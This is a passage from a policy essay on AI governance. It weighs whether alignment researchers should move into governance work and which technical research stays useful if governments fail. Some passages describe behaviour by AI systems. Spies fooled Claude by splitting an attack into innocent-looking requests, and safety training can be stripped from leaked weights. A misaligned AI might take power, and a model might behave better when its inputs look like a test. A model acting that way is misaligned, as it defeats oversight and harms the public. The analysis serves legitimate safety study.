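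The chance *g* that institutions govern obedient systems tolerably well depends on two things. Let *c* be the chance that the state can restrain harmful private operators, and *d* the chance that it does not become a harmful operator itself. If the two are independent, *g* = *cd*. With invented values of 0.5 for *c* and 0.9 for *d*, *g* is 0.45. Suppose new powers and staff raise *c* to 0.7. If *d* stays at 0.9, *g* rises to 0.63, but if the new powers also make abuse easier and *d* drops to 0.6, *g* falls to 0.42. The reform lowers *g* if *d* drops below about 0.64.

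Some measures help against both kinds of misuse, and others help against one at the expense of the other:

| Measure | Misuse by criminals or companies | Misuse by the government |
|---|---|---|
| More staff and AI tools for police and regulators | Reduces it | Makes it easier, unless outsiders can see how officials use them |
| One national project for all frontier AI | May reduce it through better security | Makes it easier, since a leader has to control only one project |
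| Publishing capable models | Makes it easier | Makes it harder, since officials can't withdraw the copies |
| Buying military AI from several developers | Reduces the damage one secretly loyal system can do | Makes it somewhat harder |
| Audits that legislators from all major parties can read | Reduces it | Makes it harder |

A leader who wanted to seize power could try to abolish the safeguards first. Forethought answers that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control, and that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy chance. This is plausible in a country with strong courts and rival parties, but it offers little reassurance to people whose government has already got rid of both.

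The critics' advice to build up institutions is incomplete unless it specifies who will oversee them. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the Council of Europe's treaty exempts national security, where a coup would be most likely to start. China regulated generative AI so quickly that it would rank near the top on governance capacity alone, but the same rules make its chatbots repeat the Communist Party's views.

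## Whether technical researchers should do governance work

Public institutions need to be strengthened and monitored, and critics of narrow alignment research would like some of its researchers to help. The usual reason for declining is comparative advantage, the argument that people should do the work in which they give up least relative to others, even if they could do other work well.

### When switching pays

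A technical researcher choosing between alignment and governance has to compare how much their own work in each field would improve the chance of a good outcome, leaving out anything that somebody else would have done in their place. They should stay in alignment if their work there would add more, even if governance is the bigger problem overall.

The earlier model of P, the chance of a good outcome, lets us compare raising *a*, the chance that AI systems obey their operators, with raising *g*, the chance that institutions govern obedient systems tolerably well. With the same invented values as before (*a* = 0.5, *g* = 0.4, *w* = 0.05), adding one percentage point to *a* raises P by 0.35 points, and adding one to *g* raises P by 0.5 points. So a researcher should switch to governance only if they would raise *g* by more than 0.7 times as much as they would have raised *a*.

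Suppose Maya could raise *a* by 0.002 over her career, or *g* by 0.001. Her alignment work would add 0.0007 to P and her governance work 0.0005, so she should stay in alignment. Joel could raise either by 0.002. His alignment work would also add 0.0007, but his governance work would add 0.0010, so he should switch to governance. The table shows what they achieve together.

| Maya | Joel | Gain in P |
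|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Alignment | 0.0014 |
| Alignment | Governance | 0.0017 |
| Governance | Alignment | 0.0012 |
| Governance | Governance | 0.0015 |

Joel is just as good at alignment as Maya. He should leave it anyway, because he gives up less by doing so.

The 0.7 depends on the state of the world, so being better at technical work isn't enough reason to stay in it. If *g* were below 0.3, Maya should switch too. She should also switch if *a* is already 0.8, which is roughly the view of someone who agrees with Casper that alignment is probably good enough. If *g* were 0.8, even Joel should stay. Nobody can estimate their own effect on a government precisely, but the arithmetic shows which beliefs a researcher is relying on.

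*Even more early-career EAs should try AI safety technical research* was written for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited time and money. In May 2023 its author withdrew the conclusion and advised most of them to try governance instead, except people with outstanding research talent or a very strong fit for something else. The author still stood by much of the reasoning, but had come to see governance as more tractable than before and alignment as less tractable.

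### How the field divides its people and money

The 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers replaced a 2022 estimate of about 300 and 100. By those figures, the number of non-technical workers grew fivefold in three years while the number of technical workers doubled. Both totals are rough, and one researcher objected that they leave out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that.

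The split matters because the next person to join a small field can usually pick up an important job that nobody is doing. Suppose that a 10% increase in staff brings a field the same amount of progress whatever its size. A typical newcomer then adds more to the smaller field. The table gives a newcomer's effect on *g* divided by their effect on *a*, with 600 people in technical work. A ratio above 0.7 favours governance. The lower row uses the guess that only a quarter of the non-technical work concerns very powerful AI.

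| People in governance | If extra staff raise *g* as easily as *a* | If they raise *g* half as easily |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 125 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

Three of the four cases favour governance for a typical newcomer. The exception is the case where governance is fairly well staffed and hard to improve, which is how many technical researchers see politics. The assumption about staff may also be wrong. Extra people may achieve almost nothing until there are enough of them, just as raising a Senate bill's support from 40 votes to 58 usually doesn't get it passed.

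The split between technical and governance work is harder to determine for funding than for people. The field's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. It has also hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. The post gives no separate total for governance, so Byrnes's guess that Coefficient Giving spends about as much on governance and outreach as on technical alignment is unconfirmed.

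Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders who together expect to give roughly $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Several pay for governance work. The Astralis Foundation supports governance work in Europe and international cooperation in Asia. Jaan Tallinn, who funds a little over half of this year's main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. (Critch sits on the two-person board of the company that runs the fund's grant rounds.) But the bulletin doesn't split the total by type of work either.

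The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has moved further from technical research towards governance than any other well-known group. It worked mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022, started to scale back its alignment programme in late 2020, and began moving into communications and governance in 2023. MIRI (2024) explained that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It projected a 2026 budget of about $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which includes most of its governance work (MIRI, 2025). It still supports a small amount of alignment research.

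If MIRI is right that hardly anyone can raise *a* in time, then even a tiny effect on *g* justifies switching to governance work. But its reasons don't fully apply to other researchers. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and the model has no term for a world where nobody builds the dangerous systems. MIRI's example is much less relevant to researchers who expect such systems to be built regardless.

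MIRI also worried that the people who had paid for its alignment research wouldn't pay for governance work. Its first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. It then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). So a well-known organisation, at least, can change direction and still raise enough money to continue.

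Other groups are adding governance work without giving up technical work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces that the research lab FAR.AI will grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and open a technical governance division that will work with policymakers in Britain, the United States and the EU.

### Whether engineers have the skill

In 2020 Christiano thought that improving institutions mattered greatly but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He is probably right about much of the work. Getting a bill out of committee takes contacts, patience and a sense of what a particular legislator can't vote for, none of which a doctorate in machine learning provides. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the non-profit Transluce, similarly argues in *Building technology to drive AI governance* that technical people who go into politics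 give up their main advantage to compete with experienced operators in a crowded field. A reader who welcomed MIRI's 2024 change of strategy still wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could do work that needs different skills. MIRI has addressed this partly by recruiting people with policy experience and writers who can explain dense material.

"Crowded" is a surprising description of AI governance advocacy, since one advocate has estimated that fewer than 60 people work on it full-time in the United States. Steinhardt may mean politics in general, where the AI safety side also faces well-paid industry lobbyists.

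The best answer to the skill objection is that governance includes many jobs, some of which only engineers can do. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* gives the examples of a government that wants to slow a rival's access to computing power, which has to define a "high-performance" chip, and one that wants to hold a company to its promises, which has to know how to verify a safety claim. If the chip definition is slightly wrong, manufacturers can sell a chip just below the line. The FRONTIER Act's 10²⁶ threshold has the same weakness.

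Steinhardt proposes that technical people build the instruments that make rules enforceable. Oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space, and the EU then required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. American fuel-economy standards depended on a machine that simulates road resistance, which let regulators test every car the same way. AI has few such instruments. Under European and Californian rules, developers are expected to evaluate their models, but without reproducible tests they largely decide how to measure themselves. Good tests also take a lot of work to build, and METR often spends person-months on a single set.

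*Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, a 2024 position paper, argues more generally that researchers should close the gap between the technical tools that regulation assumes and those that exist. It also calls for more technical experts inside governing institutions.

Some facts are also known only to a company's technical staff. Australian officials learned about the Medicare breach because people at OpenAI had reviewed their agents' old records. Sammy Martin, commenting on Critch's 2020 post, gave a more speculative reason for involving researchers. Experiments on AI agents in social dilemmas might show that they tend to coordinate in a damaging way that a particular new regulation could prevent. He argued that until someone runs those experiments, it is premature to assume that AI needs only the reforms that would improve government anyway. Christiano agreed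 that the assumption would be premature.

Steinhardt overstates what better instruments would achieve. He claims that voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI but lack measurement, cheap evaluation and well-specified options. That describes the AI Office's problems fairly well, but not those of Congress, where much of the fight over the FRONTIER Act is about whether federal law should override state law, which no test of a model will settle. He also works for an organisation that builds evaluation tools, so his advice favours his own line of work, though it may still be good advice for most engineers.

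MIRI's governance team is an example of the overlap between technical and governance work. Its researchers joined the working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to try to make the code more relevant to misaligned AI. One of them, Aaron Scher, spoke about verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. In late 2025 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. Strict specialisation would rule out all this work, which doesn't require a gift for politics but, unlike most lobbying, needs people who understand the models.

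Researchers who aren't sure whether technical or governance work suits them can test their fit for each. In one discussion of careers, someone planning to go into governance suggested that moving from a technical job to policy is easier than the reverse.

### Whether engineers have a mandate

Being excellent at writing rules does not give an engineer the right to decide them. Nobody elected alignment researchers, most of whom are well paid, live in a few cities and share many opinions. If they decided the rules for a technology that affects everyone, experts would be governing in place of society's representatives.

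Some of Filan's objections to Critch came from the opposite worry, that representatives and voters choose badly. He said he was drawing on his understanding of two books he hadn't read, *The Myth of the Rational Voter* and *The Problem of Political Authority*. He described them as arguing that democracies often choose poor policies because learning the facts isn't worth a voter's time, and that democratic government is often unjust. If that is true, it is a reason to get better information to voters and legislators, but it doesn't give engineers the right to decide in their place.

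The most convincing reply to the objection that technical researchers have no mandate to make policy is that they can inform a decision without making it. MIRI has published a draft international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence, but it binds nobody unless governments sign something like it. When a researcher tells a committee that a proposed test is easy to fool, the committee still decides whether to use the test. Legislators hear from farmers about farming and from doctors about medicine in the same way.

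This reply works less well when a technical choice contains a value judgement. Suppose a regulator asks engineers to set the pass mark for a test of whether a model refuses to help with hacking. A mark that lets through 5% of harmful requests would make models more useful to the public than a mark that lets through 1%, but it would also lead to more crime. Engineers can estimate the crime under each mark, but they have no special knowledge of how much is acceptable. A legislature could set that limit and leave engineers to find the mark that meets it. The FRONTIER Act would instead ask a licensed private body to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which would give experts a great deal of discretion, even under government rules.

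Keeping engineers out of governance wouldn't leave the decisions to the public. Staff at OpenAI already influence who gets the full hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra, and voters have no say in it. When the same people testify in public, elected representatives can at least ask them questions.

### Whether company staff have a conflict of interest

Researchers at AI companies know the most about the systems, but they also have the most money at stake. They may therefore support rules that suit their employer, perhaps without noticing.

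The companies' political spending makes the suspicion reasonable. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) described two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections, which had spent more than $37 million on races by June. One is linked to OpenAI, which wants regulation only at the federal level. Its backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million, and a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. The other network had received $20 million from Anthropic, which supports state laws such as New York's and California's. Both companies stress that they are independent of the groups. In a Republican primary in Montana, a super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for Al Olszewski's opponent. Olszewski lost by 30 points and said that as a grassroots candidate he could not compete with that kind of money.

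Anthropic presented its donation as support for sensible rules. In *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, Birnbaum quotes the company's complaint that vast resources have gone to organisations opposing safety efforts. The company may well be sincere, but given its reputation for caution, it would also gain from rules that its rivals found harder to meet. Outsiders can't tell from the donation which motive mattered more.

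Employees don't always side with their employers, however. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, reported that OpenAI staff had sided with their main competitor in their political donations. Anthropic's staff couldn't provide such strong evidence of independence, because their donations match their employer's policy. The 1,386 employees of frontier companies who signed July's letter on pacing AI development were asking for something that could cost them money. Signing a letter takes little sacrifice, but Jacob Coxon made a larger one when he resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

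Testifying for a company is different from speaking for oneself. According to X-Risk Daily (2026), an unsigned news digest, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony in May 2026 that the company no longer supported a liability shield for AI developers and now favoured compulsory outside audits. Legislators should welcome the change, but they learn from it OpenAI's position that month and very little about what its researchers think.

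Excluding company staff from governance would remove the conflict of interest, but also information that nobody else has. Legislators could do better by asking witnesses to declare their shares and having someone independent check their technical claims. Funders have also started taking precautions. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving now donates its stakes in for-profit AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy funding doesn't depend on those companies' success. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give $250 million to AI safety this year, is much harder to separate from the industry because it owns a large part of OpenAI.

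### Giving money instead of time

A researcher can also stay in technical work and fund someone else to do governance work. Suppose a governance specialist could raise *g* by 0.002, and Maya's donations cover a quarter of the specialist's cost. Her alignment work adds 0.0007 and her share of the specialist's work adds 0.00025, for a total of 0.00095, nearly twice what she would add by switching. Joel could also reach 0.00095 this way, slightly less than the 0.0010 he would add by switching. If his donations covered more than 30% of the specialist's cost, he too would add more by staying in alignment and donating.

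Well-paid researchers are in a good position to donate to politicians, and some already do. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found that Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, an average of over $12,500 per donor. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000, and many of the largest donors there appeared to work on safety. Anthropic's staff favoured candidates who want stricter AI rules, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law. "Hard money" goes straight to a campaign, which can spend it on staff or rallies as well as advertising, while a super PAC cannot coordinate with the candidate. By October, Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, described a flood of political spending from the safety side.

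How much governance a donation buys depends on whether money or people are scarcer. Coefficient Giving thinks AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, extra money mostly bids up salaries. Political advocacy may be shorter of money, because American charities may not campaign for candidates and can do only limited lobbying, so large foundations find it easier to pay for research. In an online discussion, a supporter of political advocacy on AI safety expected Anthropic money to go overwhelmingly to technical work and urged individual donors to fund advocacy groups, which the supporter considered short of money. A researcher who donates to these groups can keep doing alignment work, but the money can't replace researchers in jobs that need their technical knowledge, such as finding out whether a developer could cheat on a legally required test.

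## Technical research that stays useful if governance fails

Technical research may take years to come into use, and nobody knows how well governments will restrain AI operators by then. Researchers who stay in technical work can choose problems by asking how useful a line of research would be if governance turned out strong, weak or hostile, and whether it could do harm in any of these cases.

### A test with three futures

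Under strong governance, institutions can restrain harmful operators, and courts and voters can restrain those institutions. Under weak governance, officials mean well but can't detect or stop most misuse. Under hostile governance, the state is the harmful operator or works for one.

The table shows how ordinary alignment research and four alternatives rate on the test. The ratings are judgements, and someone with a different view of governments could reasonably change several of them.

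| Line of research | Strong governance | Weak governance | Hostile governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making systems follow their operators | High value | Mixed, since criminals benefit too | Probably harmful when officials are the operators |
| Showing that a future rule is feasible | High | Some value, if companies adopt the method anyway | Could make unjust rules easier to enforce |
| Tools for testing and auditing AI | High | Some value, since outsiders can use them | Mixed: they can expose abuse or help with surveillance |
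| Limits trained into AI systems | Medium, as a second line of defence | High for closed models, little for published ones | Some value, until officials control the model |
| Finding and repairing software flaws | Medium | High | Medium, if repairs arrive before officials exploit the flaws |

Research that is useful under every kind of governance isn't always the best choice. Suppose, on an invented scale, that auditing tools are worth 10 under strong governance, 3 under weak governance and −2 under hostile governance, while software repair is worth 4, 5 and 3. If the probabilities of strong, weak and hostile governance are 30%, 60% and 10%, auditing tools have an average value of 4.6 and software repair 4.5. If they are 30%, 50% and 20%, auditing tools average 4.1 and software repair 4.3. A fairly small change in the estimated probability of hostile governance can therefore reverse the ranking.

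### Alignment techniques that help misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain why ordinary alignment research does badly when the operator means harm. They begin with a dilemma about future AI that outperforms people at all intellectual work. If such a system is misaligned, it may take power from humanity, because power and resources help with almost any goal. If it is aligned, the people who control it could use it to dominate everyone else.

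Some philosophers doubt that misaligned AI would try to take over. One objection is that seizing enormous power has drawbacks and may serve a particular goal no better than moderate power would. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a vastly superior system would face few drawbacks in taking power and could pursue its goal directly at the same time. They add that the situation would be dangerous even if nobody could predict the system's goals. People would likewise have reason to worry if they learned that superintelligent aliens were about to reach Earth, without knowing the aliens' motives.

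The other half of the dilemma rests on the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that a fully aligned system, by definition, does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that this depends on whose goals the system pursues. If it serves only some group, everyone outside that group is at risk because their interests count for nothing. The October hacker's agents served only the hacker, so Deere's interests didn't count. But if the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside it. Alignment therefore doesn't imply misuse by definition. The partial and static kinds of alignment described earlier may also avoid the dilemma.

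This answer is hard to put into practice. A group as large as humanity may have no consistent set of goals, as in the example of the three voters who disagreed about who should control AI. Other people can also overwrite a system's original goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat the link between alignment and misuse as an empirical question. They examine particular techniques and judge that several plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

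The most widely used alignment technique is learning from feedback. In its standard form, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well with the second. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model supplies the feedback instead of people. Both methods make a model more helpful and honest, so someone planning an attack gets better help. Developers also train models to be harmless, which makes them less useful to an attacker, but a small amount of further training can undo the harmlessness training.

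In representation engineering, researchers identify patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then insert those patterns to change how the model behaves. The same method can make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also mention corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. It helps developers fix mistakes, but anyone who gains control of a corrigible system can redirect it towards a harmful goal.

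People need different levels of access to a model to exploit different techniques. Any customer can try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Retraining the chatbot with new feedback requires at least a service that lets customers adjust the model. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which only the developer has unless the weights are public or stolen.

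Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they discuss only a few techniques. They want researchers to keep working on alignment, since a technique that somewhat increases misuse may still prevent a worse disaster. But they would like more work on robustness, meaning that a model behaves reliably even when its inputs are unfamiliar or designed to mislead it. A robust Claude would have been harder for the 2025 spies to fool, and robustness research doesn't give anyone a new way to steer a model. However, a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect if its developers had chosen its goals badly. Robustness also doesn't stop a developer who wants to do harm.

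In 2020, Critch rated research on robustness to new conditions 1 out of 10 for existential safety. He also thought the field was unlikely to be neglected, because companies need reliable products and will pay for the work themselves. His point about companies is compatible with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument, which is about whether a technique makes misuse easier, not whether an outside researcher adds anything. Robustness against deliberate trickery may be the part most worth an outsider's time, because a product can sell well even if determined criminals can fool it.

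Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose "worst-case AI safety", a search for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over a system's behaviour. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by developers and by people who steal the weights. Finally, they want alignment papers to include a short assessment of how malicious people could use the technique, which researchers could start doing now without government help.

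### Showing in advance that a rule is feasible

Critch wanted researchers to prepare for the governance demands of the next 10 to 30 years by showing that engineers can meet them. Companies can more easily call a demand unrealistic when the method it requires is ten years away than when it is one year away. When one company meets a demand, its competitors also find it harder to claim that nobody can.

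Critch insisted that researchers should not exaggerate how complete their solutions are. If they did, legislators would learn to distrust claims that a rule is feasible. He rated fairness research 6 out of 10 for helping to prevent catastrophe and accountability research 8. Computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, got 7. He thought the public was already demanding fairness and would later demand the kinds of collective decision that social choice research makes possible.

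Software that detects child sexual abuse images shows how a technique can make a rule practical. People cannot look at every picture uploaded to a large website. A computer can compare each file with a list of known abuse images, but an exact comparison fails if somebody resizes the picture. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns a picture into a numerical signature that stays nearly the same after small edits. A website can then compare each upload's signature with those of known abuse images.

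When Ofcom wrote its codes under Britain's Online Safety Act, it recommended this kind of matching for many large platforms and file-sharing services. Some companies had been doing it for more than a decade, so the industry could hardly claim it was impossible. The example also shows that feasibility alone achieves little, since the Act's first safety duties took effect about 16 years after the technique appeared.

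The research was useful long before the British rules. Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2011 and found abuse images with it. Matching software is dangerous under a hostile government because it finds whatever is on its list, and officials could add protest posters. Apple announced a similar system for photographs on iPhones in August 2021. Critics warned that governments could force the company to search for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

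A comparable project for AI misuse would be to develop a way to recognise an attack that someone has split into innocent-looking requests, as the spies did with Claude. If researchers showed that it works with few false alarms, legislators could reasonably require every large developer to use it. Until then, companies can object that such a rule would make them close innocent customers' accounts. An authoritarian government could use the same monitoring to look for people organising a strike, so it would matter a great deal who receives the alerts.

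### Tools for inspectors

Policymakers often adopt rules before the tools needed to enforce them exist. In several countries they have embraced watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, although it is unclear whether current methods are good enough. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce a large catalogue of missing tools. It sorts the problems by what people need to do, such as assess a system or verify a claim, and by what they need to examine, such as training data, computing power, models or products in use.

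They expect such work to help governance in three ways. It can identify a problem that needs a rule, for instance by tracking how realistic AI-generated video has become. It can help regulators choose between rules, such as compulsory registration and disclosure. And it can make a rule enforceable, for example by giving outside auditors a reliable test that works without access to a model's internals.

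To address misuse, inspectors need three tools that depend on one another. An evaluation measures what a model can do and which requests it refuses. Verification checks whether claims about the model are true, including that customers are using the version the inspectors tested. An audit uses both to judge whether a company is keeping its promises, which requires enough access to the model and the company's records.

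Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how a good test can fail when verification is poor. For years the company sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit organisation, used portable instruments to measure cars' emissions on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that two Volkswagens polluted far more than the law allowed, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015. Similarly, an AI developer could give inspectors a more cautious model than the one it sells, or a model could behave better when its inputs look like a test.

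The Volkswagen case also suggests that technical research can be useful when governance is weak. The university researchers had no power to inspect anybody, but they had a suitable instrument and could buy or rent the cars. Outsiders could test public AI products in a similar way, and customers or insurers could act on the results. Outsiders could not test internal agents, such as the one that entered the Australian Medicare portal, unless a law or the company allowed it.

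Reuel and colleagues warn that a hostile user could abuse some of these tools. Equipment that lets officials monitor large AI training projects could also let them watch individuals who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. Researchers can reduce this danger by designing tools that reveal less. A tool that reveals only whether a company is running the approved version of a model gives a government much less information than one that copies customers' conversations.

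Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue is not a plan for solving AI governance. Many of the tools are hypothetical, some of the aims conflict, and giving researchers wide access to a model can make it easier to steal. The catalogue also excludes work that directly makes AI safer, so an alignment researcher who wanted to build its tools would be changing subject, although many of the skills carry over.

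### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Engineers could also build some of the restraint into the AI system. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents should be loyal to their operators only within the law, at least in high-stakes work such as government. Such an agent would refuse to follow an illegal order or use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

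The idea comes from the law governing human representatives. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a paper that examines the proposal, that law assumes people who act for someone else must still obey the law themselves. An employee who commits fraud for a company can go to prison. An AI agent can't, so one that pursued only its operator's interests would break the law whenever it expected the operator to get away with it.

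O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the problem with an American prisoner who will suffer permanent damage to his eyesight unless he takes a medicine every day for a month. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil-rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and forges the note, he has nobody to sue, because the system is not a "person" under that law and the state has immunity. His best protection is therefore a system that would never forge the note.

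This kind of limit would be especially useful under weak governance because it works without anyone catching the offender. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that reliable law-following agents would let governments spend less on enforcement and intrude less on privacy. Alignment research would then need less governance. Law-following agents would have refused the October hacker if they knew the website owners had not given permission. The 2025 spies avoided refusal by lying, so an agent needs reliable facts as well as knowledge of the law.

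It also needs to interpret the law. Older proposals involved translating statutes into computer code, but language models can now read statutes directly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law-school exams in 2022, while a later OpenAI model, o3, earned several A+ grades. Passing an exam is easier than deciding whether a particular action is legal when the facts are disputed and the laws of several countries apply.

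Participants in the workshop also worried that an agent could obey the law too strictly. Legislators write some rules expecting officials to enforce them only occasionally, and people resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support. Somebody has to decide how strictly the agent should obey, and whether it should follow the exact words of a law or its purpose.

The law also has gaps. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but damaging when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or scale. An agent that obeys the law could still file hundreds of applications with an overloaded public office.

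A hostile government is a harder problem because officials who control the legislature can change the law. A law-following agent refuses to help them act illegally, but it obeys once the law has changed. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow core parts of constitutional law, which is usually harder to change, but this protects people only where the constitution does.

Anthropic has tried to guard against AI-enabled coups in a way that does not depend entirely on the law. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and which describes how it wants the model to behave. The constitution asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The tests of legitimacy include whether people gain power by a process widely recognised as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can check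 them, and whether they act openly. Helping with the most extreme seizures of power is one of the few things it forbids absolutely.

The broader standard covers a leader who has rewritten the law, but it is much vaguer. Suppose a president postpones an election during a war, with a court's approval. Lawyers could work out whether this is legal, but the country might be divided over whether it is legitimate, and Claude would have to decide from whatever its operator had told it.

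### Repairing the software that criminals attack

Defensive work doesn't depend on knowing who the operator is. Once a website's flaw is fixed, an attack that relies on it fails whether it comes from a criminal, a foreign government or a runaway agent. Guest and colleagues mention such repairs as a way of "hardening" society against misuse.

AI systems can already do some of this. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, completed a two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. In the final, seven teams' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws unknown to the organisers and supplied repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task.

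Engineers can also remove a whole class of flaws. Many serious weaknesses come from programs that mishandle the computer's memory, which some newer programming languages largely prevent. Google reported that such errors fell from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after developers began writing most new code in safer languages. This is better than repairing flaws one by one, because even a more capable attacker can't find errors that the language prevents.

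A software repair protects only the systems on which it is installed. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, free software used in many websites, fixed a serious flaw. The credit-reporting company Equifax failed to install the new version on one of its systems, and that May attackers got in and took personal data about roughly 147 million people. Attackers can also study a published repair to learn where the flaw was, as Epoch AI's tests with Firefox showed. Research that makes updates automatic and safe to install may therefore matter more than research that finds more flaws.

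Judging by the October campaign, partial repairs would probably help only modestly. If repairs had protected half of the roughly 100 websites that the hacker broke into, about 50 companies would have escaped harm, but each successful break-in would have cost the hacker about $100 instead of $50, which a criminal could easily afford.

Companies can fix flaws in their products without a regulator, but a government can interfere. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days of discovering them, so officials may learn of a weakness before customers receive the fix. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret so that it could use it for spying. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, hackers published the agency's attack tool in April, and criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack in May. Computers with the fix installed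 were protected.

Defensive research also protects against only some harms. It can secure computers and, through better vaccines or disease monitoring, protect some people's health, but it can't stop a government from using obedient AI to decide whom to arrest.

### Who decides the limits

The main objection to putting limits inside AI systems is that the developer chooses them. A company that decides what counts as an illegitimate use of power is governing its customers without having been elected. Whoever holds the model's weights can also remove the limits, and outsiders may not notice if the developer changes them.

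O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law is a more legitimate source of limits than a company's values. They recall the anger in early 2024 when Google's Gemini, after the company tried to make its output more diverse, produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple. The workshop report adds that laws come from a short list of recognised sources, are usually more precise than moral principles, and have courts to settle disagreements.

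This reduces the developer's discretion but doesn't remove it. Someone must choose which country's laws an agent follows and how strictly, and O'Keefe and colleagues want legislators to make some of those choices. If legislators don't, the developer makes them by default. Leaving out limits altogether would also be a choice, because it would give every decision to the operator, who might be the October hacker.

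The point about weights is harder to answer. Guest and colleagues cited evidence in 2023 that anyone with a model's weights could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars on an ordinary computer. Safety training therefore offers little protection once the weights are public. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but it can't teach a model to recognise a coup.

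A developer or government that holds the weights privately can retrain the model too. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not resist retraining, because a model that fought its developers would be dangerous if its own judgement were wrong. If the company behaved very badly, Claude should stop helping but still not sabotage or deceive anyone. This restriction is sensible, but it means that Anthropic could use retraining to remove the limit on its own conduct.

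Even a limit that can be trained out of a model can make misuse more difficult. An executive plotting to seize power would have to get the model retrained before it would follow the order, which takes skilled people and leaves records. Some of those people might refuse or tell a journalist. The protection weakens as AI systems take over the retraining, and it is worthless if the executive can do the work alone.

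For the limits to be legitimate, somebody outside the company must be able to review them. Anthropic has made a start by publishing its limits, but its constitution covers its main, generally available models and not some specialised ones. Reviewers would also need to know which limits apply to the other models, who can change them, and whether the models behave as described. The workshop report notes that a policy on law-following AI needs a way to determine whether an agent follows the law well enough. That would be one of the auditing tools that Reuel and colleagues want, so research on internal limits and research on inspection depend on each other.

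If no trustworthy reviewer exists, developers can still choose limits that give the system as little independent power as possible. A model that refuses to help with a suspected coup leaves everyone else free to act, whereas one that reports its operator to the police or locks officians out of their computers makes a political decision on its own judgement and may be wrong. An unjustified refusal usually just delays the operator, since a person can do the task instead.
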